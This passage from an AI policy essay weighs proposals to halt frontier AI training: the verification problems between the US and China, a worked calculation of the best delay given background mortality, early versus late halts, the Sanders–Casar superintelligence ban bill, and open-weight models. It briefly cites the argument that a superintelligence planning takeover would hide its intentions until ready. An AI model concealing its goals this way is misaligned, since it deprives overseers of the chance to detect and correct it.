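Carlsmith worries much less about domestic regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly block a model without owning one. No equally neutral body exists between the United States and China. If an American company wanted permission to train a stronger model, it might have to show its methods to officials who could pass them to Beijing. Carlsmith thinks this could push countries towards sharing everything or merging their projects, which would concentrate power further and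 help followers catch up. An agreement that only forbids training avoids some of these problems because nobody has to evaluate an advanced model, but it provides no way to resume training.

The draft's reply is that the present course is more dangerous. A company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. The draft also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research.

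Their comparison is strongest if AI is about to become that powerful. Otherwise, the powers created to enforce a halt are the more immediate threat. Those powers would be more threatening if the halt began late, because it would have to cover small clusters as well as large data centres. They would also grow during a long halt, as better algorithms forced the limits on computing power down.

### The cost of waiting

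A halt would also delay whatever good more advanced AI could do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 paper in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, so each year of delay means that some of them die before it arrives. He concludes that a delay of at most a few years is usually best for them, even if the initial danger is very high, because the best length of delay depends on how quickly waiting reduces the danger.

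A simple version of the calculation shows why. Let *R*(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it after waiting *t* years, and let *m* be a person's yearly risk of dying from something else. The chance of living to see superintelligence and surviving it is

(1 − *R*(*t*))*e*^(−*mt*).

Waiting longer helps as long as *R* falls by more than *m*(1 − *R*) a year. Suppose *R* starts at 20% and halves for every two years of waiting. These invented values give the following results.

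| Yearly background risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for one person | 3.1 years |
| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for one person | 6.5 years |
| 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI | 12.2 years |

The last row treats civilisation as the thing that has to survive. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. He also objects that ignoring future generations is a glaring moral omission. By his own figures, a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks is easy to achieve for at least a few years. But he agrees with Bostrom that advocates who want to wait for something like a proof of safety could leave the world exposed to other dangers for too long.

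Dissemination affects this calculation because it can raise the background risk. If models that help people make pathogens are already in circulation, a halt does not remove them, and the yearly risk may be well above 0.1%. At 1%, the best wait in the last row falls to 5.7 years, assuming superintelligence would end the risk. Carlsmith concludes that if governments are going to pause, this is a reason to do it earlier. Vaccine factories and stockpiles built during the halt would lower the risk again and make a longer wait reasonable.

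### An early halt, a late halt and a short pause

The timing changes almost everything about what a halt requires.

| | Early halt | Late halt | Short pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it begins | Before anyone has a dangerous model | After someone has one | At any point, for a limited time |
| What governments have to control | Training and research | Training, research and inference | Large training runs |
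| What it can prevent | The dangerous capability, until the limits wear out | More dangerous capabilities than those that exist | Little, but defenders gain some time |
| Main drawback | People may give up benefits for a danger that was still far off | Enforcement reaches small clusters | Progress may jump when it ends |

An early halt is the most likely to make the argument's second premise false. It also has the weakest evidence to support it, because governments would be acting before anyone had seen the dangerous model. Stopping very early can also hold back safety research. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers worried about advanced AI had nothing resembling a general-purpose system to study, and they spent much of their time on theory and toy experiments. A halt now would hold back safety research less, since researchers could spend years studying the models they already have.

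A halt in December 2026 would be late for hacking, because anyone can download Kimi K3, which can attack small, weakly defended networks, and better closed models exist. It may also be late for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, though the evidence is weaker. It could still be early for AI that designs new pathogens or does AI research without human help.

A late halt can still limit the spread of dangerous capabilities if it covers followers as well as leaders. Chinese and American developers could no longer match Mythos Preview with large training runs of their own, so its abilities would spread mainly through theft and distillation. But the draft leaves distillation fairly open. It would let anyone use 10²² FLOP without approval, about a three-hundredth of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is enough to train the model further on nearly 50 billion tokens, and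 in some cases a thousand good examples are enough to distil a skill. To keep the best existing abilities scarce, governments would also have to control access to the closed models.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that combines a permanent halt with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

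The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

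The ban on precursors is the part most relevant to dissemination, because it is tied to fixed levels of ability and would apply however little compute a developer used. The pause is less suited to this purpose. Its length would depend on how fast the government could hire people and write rules, not on how long defenders need. Its threshold is ten times the draft agreement's and would weaken over time in the same way. At 10-fold yearly progress, a model trained just below the threshold after a year would match one that took 10²⁶ operations at the start.

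The bill would also bind only the United States at first, though it would commit the government to seek international agreements. Scher and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. According to Roll Call, Casar responded to people who oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a fair argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what Chinese developers would do in the meantime. The bill has some support from employees of AI companies, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

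### Halting the frontier without banning open weights

Some supporters of open-weight models suspect that people who want to stop superintelligence also want to ban open weights. Scott Alexander, who shares the worry about superintelligence, disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral and that he knows of none that has made a ban central to its campaigning. A few have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they treat this as a side effect.

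Alexander treats the two dangers differently because he thinks governments tend to react to disasters and seldom prepare for them. A superintelligence planning to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to act beforehand. Criminals with open-weight models would probably cause some smaller disasters first, and governments would then respond. He admits this is less certain for biological weapons, because attacks are rare and AI might improve too quickly for a small attack to come first.

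A government that waits for the first attack before banning open weights can stop the next release, but it cannot recall the model the attacker used. Alexander's approach of waiting for a warning is reasonable if the models published before that attack can do only limited harm. If one of them could already help somebody start a pandemic, the ban would come too late.

An early halt avoids this difficulty. If no developer may train a model above the dangerous level, the weights of every legal model are safe to publish, at least with respect to catastrophic misuse. The draft agreement therefore accepts that people will keep using the open-weight models they have, and limits only how much further they may train them. But it would prohibit researchers from publishing a much more efficient way to train general-purpose AI. Under a late halt, governments would have to forbid the publication of any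 dangerous model that already existed and protect its weights from theft for as long as the halt lasted.
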